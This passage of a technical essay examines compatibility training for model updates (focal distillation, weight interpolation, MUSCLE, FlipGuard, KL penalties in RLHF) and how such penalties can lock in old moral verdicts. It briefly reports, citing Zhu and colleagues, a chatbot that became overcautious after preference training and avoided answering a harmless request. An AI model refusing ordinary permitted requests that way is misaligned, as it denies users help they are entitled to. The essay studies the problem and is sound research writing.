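One method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training. With the bonus, the model can get the new categories right without learning large margins for them, but it has to learn the margins for the old categories without that help. When the bonus is removed after training, the model's predictions are biased towards the old categories.

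Too large a bonus would make the model bad at the new categories. The researchers therefore distil from two teachers, the old model and a second new model trained in the ordinary way. The student model learns from each teacher's correct predictions, so the method needs labels as well as both teachers' outputs.

On ImageNet, one variant lowered the NFR from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost the same overall error rate as ordinary training (32.8% and 32.9%). The better of the two focal distillation variants tested reached 7.55%. Applied to moral verdicts, the method would make a new version less likely to answer "it depends", which would be useful only if the old two-way verdicts were mostly sound.

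### Averaging several models

Developers can also reduce negative flips without comparing the new model with the old one during training. Yan and colleagues used ensembles, each of which averaged the outputs of 16 networks trained on the same data. When both the old and new versions were ensembles, the NFR was 1.70%, lower than with focal distillation, and the error rate fell to 26.0%.

Ensembles work because some of a network's errors depend on its random starting values. These errors differ between networks, so averaging the networks' outputs removes many of them. Adding more networks kept lowering the NFR after accuracy had stopped improving. But running 16 networks for every answer takes much more computation than running one, and in this experiment the old version had to be an ensemble too.

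On language tasks, the better method depended on the update. When Xie and colleagues retrained the same BERT model, a vote among five models cut the average NFR by 56%, compared with 31% for distillation. When they moved to a larger BERT, distillation cut it by 36% and voting by 21%. Random variation probably accounts for less of the difference between two unlike models, so averaging it out by voting helps less.

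A cheaper option is to average the parameters themselves. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continued training the old model on a larger dataset and then mixed the two versions:

mixed parameter = w × old parameter + (1 − w) × new parameter

The value w sets how much of the old model is mixed into the new one, from none at w = 0 to all of it at w = 1. On three text-classification datasets, mixing produced up to three times fewer negative flips. In all but one of the experiments, some value of w above zero reduced negative flips while matching the accuracy of ordinary retraining. The developer needs labels to choose w, but not to mix the models. The method requires both models to have the same design, and it retains the old model's behaviour, right or wrong.

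### Language models

An ideal update would have an NFR of zero, and Xie and colleagues first wrote this as a strict condition on training. The condition is hard to enforce because an answer either flips or doesn't, so a small change in the parameters usually leaves the NFR unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. They replaced the condition with a KL penalty, which changes smoothly, and applied it only to examples on which the new model was currently making a negative flip.

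Zhang could set a strict limit because the "none of the above" filter needs only a threshold and can be added without retraining the model. The limit allowed the filter to lose 0.5% of answers on separate calibration questions. In the test, the filter lost 8 right answers out of 5,626 questions and correctly declined 74% of the unanswerable ones.

Echterhoff and colleagues developed MUSCLE for large language models, which are expensive to retrain in full. Developers often fit such a model to a task by leaving its parameters fixed and training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. When a new base model arrives, MUSCLE works as follows:

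1. Train an ordinary adapter for the task on the new base model.
2. Make a copy, the "compatibility adapter", and continue training it on the same task.
3. At each token of the training text, check whether the model with the compatibility adapter predicts the right next token.
4. If it does, pull its probabilities towards those of the new model with the ordinary adapter. If it doesn't, pull them towards those of the old model.

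MUSCLE uses the tokens of a reference text as labels. It does not check whether the old model was right, so when both models are wrong, it trains the new model towards the old model's mistake. This should also lower the extended NFR.

In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, MUSCLE cut the NFR on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage by 41%, from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, perhaps because the compatibility adapter combined what the two models had learned. That extra accuracy explains part of the fall in NFR. Relative NFR, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by only about a fifth, from 52% to 41%.

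MUSCLE's benefit was small when the old model was weak. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on school arithmetic, it reduced the NFR by 0.04 percentage points and lowered the new model's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

Echterhoff and colleagues also compared rules for when to follow the old model, using a test of everyday physical reasoning:

| Follow the old model | Change in NFR | Change in positive flip rate | Change in accuracy |
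|---|---|---|---|
| **where the model in training is wrong** | −34% | +0.5 points | +4.5 points |
| **where the old model is right** | −20% | −0.6 points | +1.7 points |
| **everywhere** | −26% | −0.8 points | +2.2 points |

Following the old model only where it was right reduced negative flips less than following it everywhere, as Yan and colleagues also found. The most effective rule was to follow the old model only where the new model was currently wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that MUSCLE could also pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

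Some recent methods train without labels. *Heirloom* (2026) carries a phone user's personal settings over to a new base model by training it to match the old personal model's probabilities on stored inputs. In two of three upgrades, this preserved more of the old model's correct answers than retraining on the user's labels did. But it also tended to preserve the wrong answers, and retraining corrected more of them. Matching the full probabilities gave accuracy 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than matching only the old model's top answer.

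*Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the prompts that developers have tuned for particular tasks and leaves the updated model unchanged. Each adjusted prompt should make the new model behave as the old model did with the old prompt. A developer could use this approach to keep verdicts stable in one application, such as message screening, without constraining the model in others.

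### The KL penalty in preference training

Chatbots usually go through a further stage in which they learn which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop it from drifting too far, they commonly subtract a penalty:

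objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger value of this β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves it less freedom to increase reward, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This β is unrelated to the focal weight in positive-congruent training.

The effect on a single moral case is easy to calculate. The best possible result under this objective is

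new odds of a verdict = starting odds × e^(reward advantage ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model answers "wrong" 10% of the time and "permissible" 90%, and the reward model scores "wrong" one point higher. With β = 1, training raises the share of "wrong" to 23%. With β = 0.5 the share is 45%, and with β = 0.25 it is 86%.

Because the penalty contains no reference answer, it resists a change away from "permissible" equally whether that verdict was right or wrong. This makes it more like ordinary distillation than focal distillation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the penalty also prevents the trained model from ever producing an answer to which the starting model gives a probability of exactly zero.

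According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), the starting model is almost always the new version itself after an initial round of training on example answers, rather than the previous release. The penalty therefore usually keeps a new version close to an earlier stage of itself. It protects the previous release's verdicts only if the developer built the new version from that release, or if both happened to start with similar verdicts.

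Developers can loosen the pull by resetting the reference, which means replacing the starting model with the current one after each round of training. In the example with β = 1, the share of "wrong" would rise to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 69% after three. Gradually reducing β would in theory give the same results. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better in experiments, apparently because they keep the model near answers that the reward model had already scored well.

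Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale reasoning training that succeeded without it, and stresses that the penalty cannot correct a faulty reward. If the reward model scores bad moral advice higher than good advice, the penalty only limits how far the chatbot moves towards the bad advice.

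### FlipGuard: a penalty only where answers get worse

FlipGuard, by Zhu and colleagues, applies the idea of focal distillation to preference training. It pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour only where it seems to have got worse. Free-text answers have no labels to show where this has happened, so the method uses a substitute that depends on the kind of training.

In RLHF with PPO, a common training algorithm, the reward model scores the starting model's answer and the current model's answer to the same question. FlipGuard counts a negative flip if

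reward of the starting answer − reward of the current answer > ε

where ε is a small allowance for noise. The other kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns directly from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. It has no separate reward model, so FlipGuard checks whether the preferred answer has become less likely:

log probability under the starting model − log probability under the current model > ε

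Wherever the condition holds, FlipGuard adds a penalty to the ordinary preference loss:

penalty = −γ × log(current probability of the better answer)

The better answer is the starting model's own in PPO and the one people preferred in DPO. The weight γ is usually small, at 0.005 or 0.01, so the penalty doesn't overwhelm the preference training.

Among the datasets was CVALUES, a Chinese collection that tests whether models answer safely and responsibly. Two AI judges compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model, on about 600 questions from experts. The NFR is the share of answers that the judge considered worse:

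| | NFR by Llama 3 70B | NFR by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 24.6% | 20.1% |
| **PPO, penalty on every example** | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| **PPO with FlipGuard** | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| **DPO** | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| **DPO, penalty on every example** | 39.8% | 41.9% |
| **DPO with FlipGuard** | 31.3% | 28.0% |

FlipGuard did better than both ordinary training and the unfiltered penalty. Ordinary DPO badly damaged this model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers raised γ to 1, at least 100 times its usual value. Much of the large improvement with DPO may therefore come from repairing a failed training run.

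The result is also weak evidence about moral verdicts. The two CVALUES questions that Zhu and colleagues print are about the use of a degree in ancient writing systems and the importance of low-level perception in computer vision. A judge can consider an answer worse because it is vague or badly organised, even if the values it expresses have not changed.

The NFR varied greatly with the judge. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, one model trained with DPO had an NFR of 24.1% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 55.9% with a reward model. FlipGuard lowered these rates to 20.6%, 31.9% and 46.7%.

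Ties account for part of the spread. Llama 3 scored about 38% of comparisons as ties, GPT-4 Turbo 25% and the reward model 4%. But even with ties excluded, the starting model's answer won 39% of comparisons according to Llama 3 and 58% according to the reward model, so the judges disagreed on whether the training had made the answers better or worse overall.

With PPO, a reward model determines which changes FlipGuard penalises. If the reward model scores strict moral advice lower than lenient advice, FlipGuard will treat a move towards strictness as a negative flip and train against it.

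### Focal distillation on one moral case

Suppose a training case describes someone who tells a friend that she likes a present when she doesn't. The old version gives "permissible" a probability of 80% and "wrong" 20%, so its verdict is "permissible". The developer uses Yan and colleagues' weights, α = 1 and β = 5, and trains the new version in four steps:

1. Record the old version's probabilities, 80% and 20%. This needs no reference answer.
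2. Compare the old verdict with the reference answer. If they match, the filter is 1 + 5 = 6. If not, it is 1.
3. Calculate the ordinary loss from the probability that the new version currently gives to the reference answer.
4. Add the filter times the distance between the two versions' outputs, and adjust the new version's parameters to reduce the total.

The loss uses the reference answer in two places. The ordinary loss trains the new version to give that answer, and the filter uses it to determine how strongly the new version should follow the old one.

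With KL divergence as the distance, and without the flattening that Yan and colleagues needed for images, the total loss on this case is lowest when

new probability = (reference + filter × old probability) ÷ (1 + filter)

where "reference" is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for the other verdict. If the reference answer is "permissible", the new probability of "permissible" is (1 + 6 × 0.8) ÷ 7, or 83%. If the reference answer is "wrong", it is (0 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 2, or 40%. Logit matching has no such simple formula, but its lowest point can be found numerically:

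| Reference answer | Filter | New probability of "permissible", KL divergence | New probability of "permissible", logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"permissible"** | 6 | 83% | 81% |
| **"wrong"** | 1 | 40% | 56% |

With logit matching, the new version would keep the verdict "permissible" even though the reference answer is "wrong". The base weight α alone is enough to cause this. In real training, the same parameters must fit thousands of cases, so the result for any one case would differ, but logit matching still pushes it toward the old version's verdict.

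The filter is also very sensitive to single votes on contested cases. If 13 of 25 people say "permissible", the old version's verdict matches the majority and the filter is 6. If one of those 13 switches, the reference answer reverses and the filter drops to 1. With KL divergence, that switch lowers the new version's probability of "permissible" from 83% to 40%.

A developer could avoid the jump by using the share of people who agree with the old verdict, both in the filter and as the reference:

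filter = α + β × share who agree with the old verdict

At 13 votes out of 25, the share is 52%, the filter is 3.6 and the new probability of "permissible" is 74%. At 12 votes, the probability is 73%. One person's vote no longer decides the result, but the new probability stays close to the old version's 80% on either side of the even split.

This calculation requires votes on every training case, whereas a developer can estimate an NFR from judgments on 1,000 test cases. Focal distillation needs a reference answer wherever the filter applies. If the developer saves money by taking those answers from a reward model or another AI judge, that model's moral judgments determine which old verdicts the new version will keep.

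## When compatibility training blocks wanted moral change

Suppose a developer's current model gives the verdict "permissible" on keeping a hen in a cage too small for it to turn round. The developer now thinks this is wrong and wants the next version's verdict to be "wrong". Ordinary training on a corrected reference answer would probably change the verdict. Compatibility training adds a penalty that pulls the new version towards the old one. Its effect on the hen case depends on which reference answers the developer uses and which cases the penalty covers.

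### Corrected and uncorrected reference answers

The penalty does not block a wanted change if the developer corrects the reference answer and applies the penalty only where the old version's verdict matches the corrected answer. In the hen case, the old verdict, "permissible", no longer matches, so Bansal and colleagues' penalty on new errors is zero. The model can learn the new verdict as it would in ordinary training, and the change counts as a positive flip.

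If nobody has corrected the reference answer, the old version still counts as right about the hen, and the penalty protects the verdict the developer wants to replace. The same happens if the developer corrects the answers but reuses a stored list of the cases the old version "got right". Zhu and colleagues' FlipGuard has a similar weakness if its reward model was trained on preferences collected before the change of mind.

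Some penalties apply to every case, whether or not the old version was right. Ordinary distillation and the base weight α in Yan and colleagues' focal distillation both work this way. With such penalties, correcting the reference answer helps but may not be enough.

Compatibility research has mostly set this problem aside. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes a standard assumption in the field, that the old and new training data come from the same distribution, so a given input keeps the same correct answer or mix of answers. Träuble and colleagues make a similar assumption about the images they use to estimate reliability and the images they relabel. The assumption is reasonable for photographs of dogs, but it excludes cases where a developer changes its mind about which moral verdict is correct.

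### How strong a pull a correction can overcome

We can calculate how much support a new verdict needs when the penalty covers every case. Suppose the new training data contain many votes on the hen case, and a share t of them are for "wrong". The old version gives "wrong" a probability of a, and the new version will give it a probability of q. With distillation, the loss on this case is

loss = −t × log q − (1 − t) × log(1 − q) + λ × KL

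The first two terms are the ordinary loss, averaged over the votes. KL is the divergence of the old version's probabilities from the new version's:

KL = a × log(a ÷ q) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) ÷ (1 − q))

Collecting the parts that depend on q gives

loss = −(t + λa) × log q − (1 − t + λ(1 − a)) × log(1 − q) + a constant

An expression of this form is lowest when q equals the first weight divided by the sum of the two:

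q = (t + λa) ÷ (1 + λ)

The new version's probability is therefore a weighted average of the new votes and the old version's probability.

The new version's verdict is "wrong" if q is above 0.5, which requires

t > 0.5 + λ × (0.5 − a)

If the old version gave "wrong" a probability of 10%, the new version switches to "wrong" only when more than 70% of the votes support that verdict at λ = 0.5, or more than 90% at λ = 1. At λ = 1.25 the threshold reaches 100%, so even a unanimous vote produces a tie. With any stronger penalty, the new version keeps the old verdict whatever the new data contain.

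| Old probability of "wrong" | Votes needed at λ = 0.5 | Votes needed at λ = 1 | Votes needed at λ = 2 | Out of reach from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 74.5% | 99% | impossible | λ = 1.02 |
| **10%** | 70% | 90% | impossible | λ = 1.25 |
| **30%** | 60% | 70% | 90% | λ = 2.5 |
| **45%** | 52.5% | 55% | 60% | λ = 10 |

The penalty gives the most protection to verdicts that the old version gave with high confidence. This is useful when confident verdicts are more likely to be right. But a model trained in a society that saw nothing wrong with keeping animals in small cages would also call the practice acceptable with high confidence, and that is the kind of verdict a moral reformer would most want to change.

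Penalties that apply only where the old version matches the reference answer can also cause resistance if the developer trains on individual votes. Each remaining vote for "permissible" matches the old verdict and switches the penalty on. With an old probability of 10% for "wrong", the methods from the previous section need the following support:

| Training method | Share of votes for "wrong" must exceed |
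|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 50% |
| **Imitation of the old version only where it matches the vote, λ = 1** | 64% |
| **Penalty on new errors, λ = 1** | 67% |
| **Distillation on every vote, λ = 1** | 90% |
| **Focal distillation with KL divergence, α = 1 and β = 5** | 97% |

If the developer replaces the votes with one corrected reference answer, t becomes 100% and all five methods produce the verdict "wrong". The last two give "wrong" a probability of only 55%, so nearly half of users would still get the old verdict. Logit matching would keep the old verdict, with "permissible" at 69%.

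### When similar cases pull on one another

These thresholds assume that the model can fit each case separately. In a real model, the same parameters produce all the verdicts, so training on one case affects similar ones.

In the extreme case, a model can't tell 100 cases about caged animals apart and gives them all the same probability of "wrong". The old version put that probability at 10%, so its verdict on all of them is "permissible". The developer corrects 60 of the reference answers to "wrong", exempts those cases from the distillation penalty, and applies the penalty with λ = 1 to the other 40. Ordinary training would change the verdict on all 100 cases, because most of the reference answers are now "wrong". With the penalty on the other 40, the verdict changes only if the developer corrects at least 65 answers, by the same calculation that gave 64% in the table. The model therefore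 keeps "permissible" on all 100 cases, including the 60 that the developer corrected and exempted.

Whether this is a good result depends on the 40 cases. If they are about animals recovering from surgery, for which a small cage is justified, the penalty has protected 40 sound verdicts but also kept 60 bad ones. If the developer overlooked them, the penalty has kept 100 bad verdicts. A real model can tell most cases apart to some degree, so the effect would be weaker, but the penalty on similar cases would still partly hold an exempted case to its old verdict.

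### A series of small updates

A developer may also limit change directly, for example by rejecting any new version that flips more than 1% of the previous version's verdicts. Suppose the developer wants to change 120 verdicts out of 1,000. Each release can change at most 10, so the correction takes at least 12 releases. If half of the permitted flips are accidental, it takes at least 24.

The same cap does little to stop unwanted change. A model could become slightly more lenient about lying with every release, flipping 10 verdicts each time. Every release would pass, because the developer compares it only with the one before. After 12 releases, the model could differ from the original on 120 verdicts without ever failing a check.

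Also comparing each release with a fixed earlier version would catch the drift. A 3% cap against last year's version would limit the drift to 30 verdicts, but it would limit the wanted correction to 30 as well, unless the developer exempted it. A 1% cap is also hard to enforce, since all three models that Huang ran twice changed more than 1% of their answers between runs.

For distillation, the choice of comparison determines whether a correction is late or never happens. Suppose the corrected answer to the hen case is "wrong", the original version gave it a probability of 10%, and the developer uses λ = 2 for every release:

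| Probability of "wrong" | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distilling from the previous release** | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| **Distilling from the original version** | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If developers distill each release from the previous one, the pull toward the old verdict weakens, and the correction succeeds in the second release. The old verdict remains permanently if they distill every release from the original instead. A mistaken reference answer would also take effect in the second release, so distilling from the previous release delays mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

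A fixed limit on churn puts large corrections at a further disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues showed that such a limit is equivalent to distillation, and derived a maximum weight for the new data relative to the old model. This maximum halves when the typical distance between the new answers and the old model's probabilities doubles. Because one weight applies to all cases, a large revision of verdicts about animals would also slow unrelated corrections.

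### Evidence from other tasks

No published experiment appears to have measured how much compatibility training keeps a model from adopting corrected moral reference answers. The nearest evidence comes from risk prediction, image recognition and political questions.

Bansal and colleagues plotted accuracy against backward trust compatibility (BTC) at different values of λ for their three prediction tasks. The curves were mostly flat over their first half, and accuracy fell mainly in the second. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers use such curves to choose a λ for their own application.

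The correct answers in these tasks never changed, so the flat part of the curve doesn't show that mild penalties are harmless to a moral correction. BTC leaves out the corrected cases because the old version is wrong on them by the corrected answers. If a penalty blocked half of the corrections to 100 of 1,000 verdicts, overall accuracy would be 5 points lower, but the curve would not show whether the loss came from blocked corrections or from ordinary errors elsewhere.

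Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, measured the two separately. They kept the images the same and revised the categories, for instance by splitting "vehicle" into "car" and "truck" or by changing which features determine a bird's category. Each training method received four newly labelled examples per changed category. The results show how often each model was right, by the new categories, on images whose label had changed and on images whose label had not:

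| | Revised images | Unrevised images |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model, unchanged** | 51.6% | 94.2% |
| **Ordinary retraining** | 84.7% | 80.1% |
| **Distillation from the old model** | 76.2% | 92.1% |
| **Selective method** | 88.9% | 93.4% |

Distillation protected the unrevised images but held back the revision by 8.5 points compared with ordinary retraining. In ordinary retraining, the new labels also changed answers that should have stayed the same. Going from one example per changed category to 16 raised ordinary retraining's accuracy on revised images from 74.2% to 90.1%, but lowered it on unrevised ones from 84.8% to 74.2%.

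The selective method, SemReWrite, did better on both. It compares the old and new written definitions of the categories and uses the few new examples to estimate how strongly the revision affects each image. The higher the estimate, the weaker the pull towards the old model. A further penalty lowers the probability of the outdated answer. Without the estimate, accuracy on unrevised images fell to 82.2%, while accuracy on revised ones hardly changed.

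Some of the figures are unexplained. The old model should seldom be right on images whose correct label has changed, yet it scored 51.6% on them. In a test of five successive revisions, overall accuracy after the first was 88.7%, lower than on either the revised images (89.2%) or the unrevised ones (93.5%), which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole test. The results are still good evidence that distillation can hold back a revision, but the exact effect sizes may not be reliable.

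### When a model acquires its values

Language models are trained in several stages, so a developer also has to decide at which stage to introduce a correction. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned from example answers, and then through preference training. At intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

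After supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration. Both shifts matched the leaning of the training answers. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

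Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, although on climate change the probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 points with another method, SimPO. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in style.

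To separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, the researchers created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Even with these pairs, PPO barely changed a Llama model's views on immigration. The probability of a supportive answer did not change when supportive answers were preferred, and fell by only 2 points when opposing answers were preferred. The model's views changed more when the researchers weakened PPO's KL penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model.

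DPO, which also uses the fine-tuned model as a reference, raised support by 53 points when the data favoured the side the model already leaned towards. When the data favoured the other side, the model moved only part of the way. But SimPO, which has no reference model, raised support by only 15 points. It stops widening the gap once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. So a pull towards an old model is only one of the things that can limit a change in values.

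The KL penalty usually ties a new version to its own fine-tuned state, so the timing of a correction matters. If the developer puts the new verdict on the hen into the example answers, the penalty later helps preserve it. If the new verdict first appears in the preference data, the penalty works against it. A compatibility penalty during supervised fine-tuning would probably block a correction most, because that stage shapes a model's values most. Bhatia and colleagues studied political positions in models with at most 8 billion parameters, so researchers would still need to check this on moral cases.

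### The case for resistance

Resistance to change is useful if most changes are accidental, and many of them are. Yan and colleagues traced some to random initialization, and Srivastava and colleagues traced others to noisy training data. Some accidental changes also affect a model's values. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that became too cautious during preference training. When a user asked for the world's toughest questions, the model listed some before this training but avoided a direct answer after it.

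People's moral judgments also vary from one day to the next. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, and participants completed three to five sessions. On average, they gave a different answer to the same choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when the considerations were more evenly balanced.

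If a developer trains on new votes that vary like this, a moderate penalty can prevent many accidental flips. Suppose the old version gave "wrong" a probability of 30% on a contested case, and the developer collects votes from 25 randomly chosen people. Ordinary training changes the verdict if at least 13 of them say "wrong". With distillation at λ = 0.5, the threshold is 60%, so it takes 16 votes. The chance that the verdict changes is then:

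| True share of people who say "wrong" | Ordinary training | Distillation, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **45%** | 31% | 4% |
| **55%** | 69% | 24% |
| **80%** | over 99% | 98% |

In the first row, most people still agree with the old verdict, and the penalty prevents nearly all of the mistaken changes. In the last row, a clear majority holds the new view, and the penalty makes almost no difference. The drawback appears in the middle row, where a narrow majority holds the new view and the penalty usually blocks it. A developer could reasonably accept this, since a narrow majority is weak evidence that the new verdict is better. But this argument holds only if λ is low, because at λ = 2 the threshold in this example would be 90%.

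Defenders can add that compatibility training need not block wanted changes at all, because the developer can exempt them. SemReWrite did something close to this for images. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) shows how exemption can work when the change is to a written rule. If a bank lowers its threshold for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between those amounts can change category. Lamaakal's program compares the old and new rules, traces which past records depend on the difference, relabels those it can, and sends unclear ones to people. In tests on several kinds of data, it re-examined 14.7% of the records and caught 94.6% of those that the new rule affected.

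### Knowing which cases to exempt

This defence works only if somebody already knows which cases to exempt. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues prove that no method can work this out from unlabelled inputs alone. If the images stay the same and only their correct labels change, no test can detect the change better than chance. The same is true of moral cases. Questions about caged hens may look exactly as they did five years ago, even though the developer now thinks the answers should be different.

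A written policy helps, but moral policies are rarely as exact as a payment limit. A developer might write that it is wrong to confine an animal so tightly that it can't move normally, unless there is a strong reason. Human reviewers would then have to do much of the work, deciding in each case what counts as a strong reason. Lamaakal's program missed 5.4% of affected records, which suggests that even exact rules leave gaps.

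New votes are also an uncertain guide. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer considerations over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A participant who starts to ignore a patient's past crimes may have thought harder about fairness or just be tired. Developers can't tell which from the choices alone, and the researchers conclude that developers need to learn why people change their minds before deciding which answer a model should follow.

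One shortcut is to exempt every case on which the old version disagrees with the new reference answer. Jiang and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on data with no revised labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they measured the lowest churn a model could reach while staying as accurate as one trained without any penalty. This was 45.8% with the exemption and 29.1% with distillation on every image. They explain that a single label can disagree with the old model by chance, especially when the old model gave several answers almost equal probability, so ignoring the old model in all such cases discards useful information. A developer should therefore exempt only deliberate corrections.

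Exempting planned corrections from the penalty also can't protect improvements that nobody planned. A new version that reasons better might give the same verdict on two similar cases that its predecessor judged differently. The changed verdict would not be on any list of corrections, so the penalty would discourage it along with the accidental flips. This seems to be the strongest reason against heavy compatibility training on contested cases, because relying on a list of exemptions assumes that the developer will always identify a needed change before the model does.

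Resistance may also slow moral change among people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people whose AI assistants keep a running estimate of their values. Each person gradually adjusts to changing social conditions, while the assistant pulls them back towards the values it has recorded. If conditions change at a steady rate, the person lags behind by

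lag = (1 ÷ person's rate of adjustment) × (1 + strength of the pull ÷ assistant's rate of updating)

With the paper's standard settings, the lag is (1 ÷ 0.05) × (1 + 0.1 ÷ 0.1), or 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updates half as fast, the lag grows to 60 steps. Recovery after a sudden change also took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when the assistant updated slowly as well. Tomašev and colleagues see a risk of "value lock-in", in which people and their assistants keep each other's outdated values in place.

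Assistants in this model adapt to individual users, so it doesn't directly describe successive releases of one assistant. But something similar could happen if people take moral advice from an assistant and developers then use those people's votes as reference answers. The old verdict would lower t, the share of votes for the new verdict, and compatibility training would also penalize the new verdict.

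The model also equates the best values with those that suit current conditions, so slower adjustment counts as a loss almost by definition. If a society were becoming crueller, the same lag would be a benefit. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral necessity, and they find that a strong pull provides consistency where norms are stable or change slowly.

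Developers can also limit the harm of a deliberate change by telling users about it. Bansal and colleagues point out that frequent retraining of users takes time, and that the differences between two versions are often too irregular to summarise. A planned moral correction is easier to explain. A single sentence, such as "The model now judges close confinement of animals more strictly", lets users decide whether to keep relying on the model for such questions. For planned changes, exempting the affected cases from the compatibility penalty and announcing the change is better than letting the penalty slow it down.

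### A test on moral cases

Researchers could measure the effect of compatibility training on moral change with a fairly small experiment. They would take 1,000 moral cases on which an existing model usually gives the reference answer, and reverse the reference answer for 100 of them, for example by changing it from "permissible" to "wrong" in all the cases about confined animals. The new answers don't have to be morally better, since the experiment tests whether training can produce the change.

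The researchers would then train new versions with different penalty strengths, such as λ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, and report two results for each:

uptake = corrected cases on which the new version gives the new verdict ÷ 100

NFR on the other cases = negative flips among the 900 ÷ 900

A single overall NFR would be misleading. Suppose the old version gave the old reference answer on all 100 corrected cases. If the researchers score by the old answers, a new version that adopts every correction is penalised with 100 negative flips and an NFR of at least 10%. If they score by the new answers, the old version was wrong on all 100, so these cases can't produce negative flips even if the new version adopts none of the corrections.

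The threshold formula predicts uptake when distillation is applied to every case. Suppose that, of 100 corrected cases, the old version gave the new verdict a probability of 1% on 40, 10% on 30 and 30% on 30. If the model could fit each case separately, uptake would be 100% up to λ = 1, 30% at λ = 1.5 and zero at λ = 3. A lower measured uptake would suggest that training on the uncorrected cases is preventing the model from adopting some of the corrections. The researchers should ask about each case several times, in new wordings, so that a model can't succeed by memorising the training text.

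The most useful experiment would compare ordinary training, distillation on every case, distillation on all but the 100 corrected cases, and a penalty applied only where the old version matches the corrected answers. The researchers should train with each method several times, using different random starting values, and run the old version twice to measure how often its verdicts change between identical runs. With 100 corrected cases, an uptake of 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the experiment would detect large differences between methods but not small ones.

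A second round could simulate noise in the training data by reversing 100 reference answers chosen at random instead of 100 of one kind. The threshold formula treats both kinds of reversal alike, but in a real model related corrections may reinforce one another while random reversals do not. If uptake stayed high for related corrections but fell for random reversals, compatibility training could filter out noise without blocking much deliberate change. If uptake fell for both, a developer would have to list the exemptions by hand.
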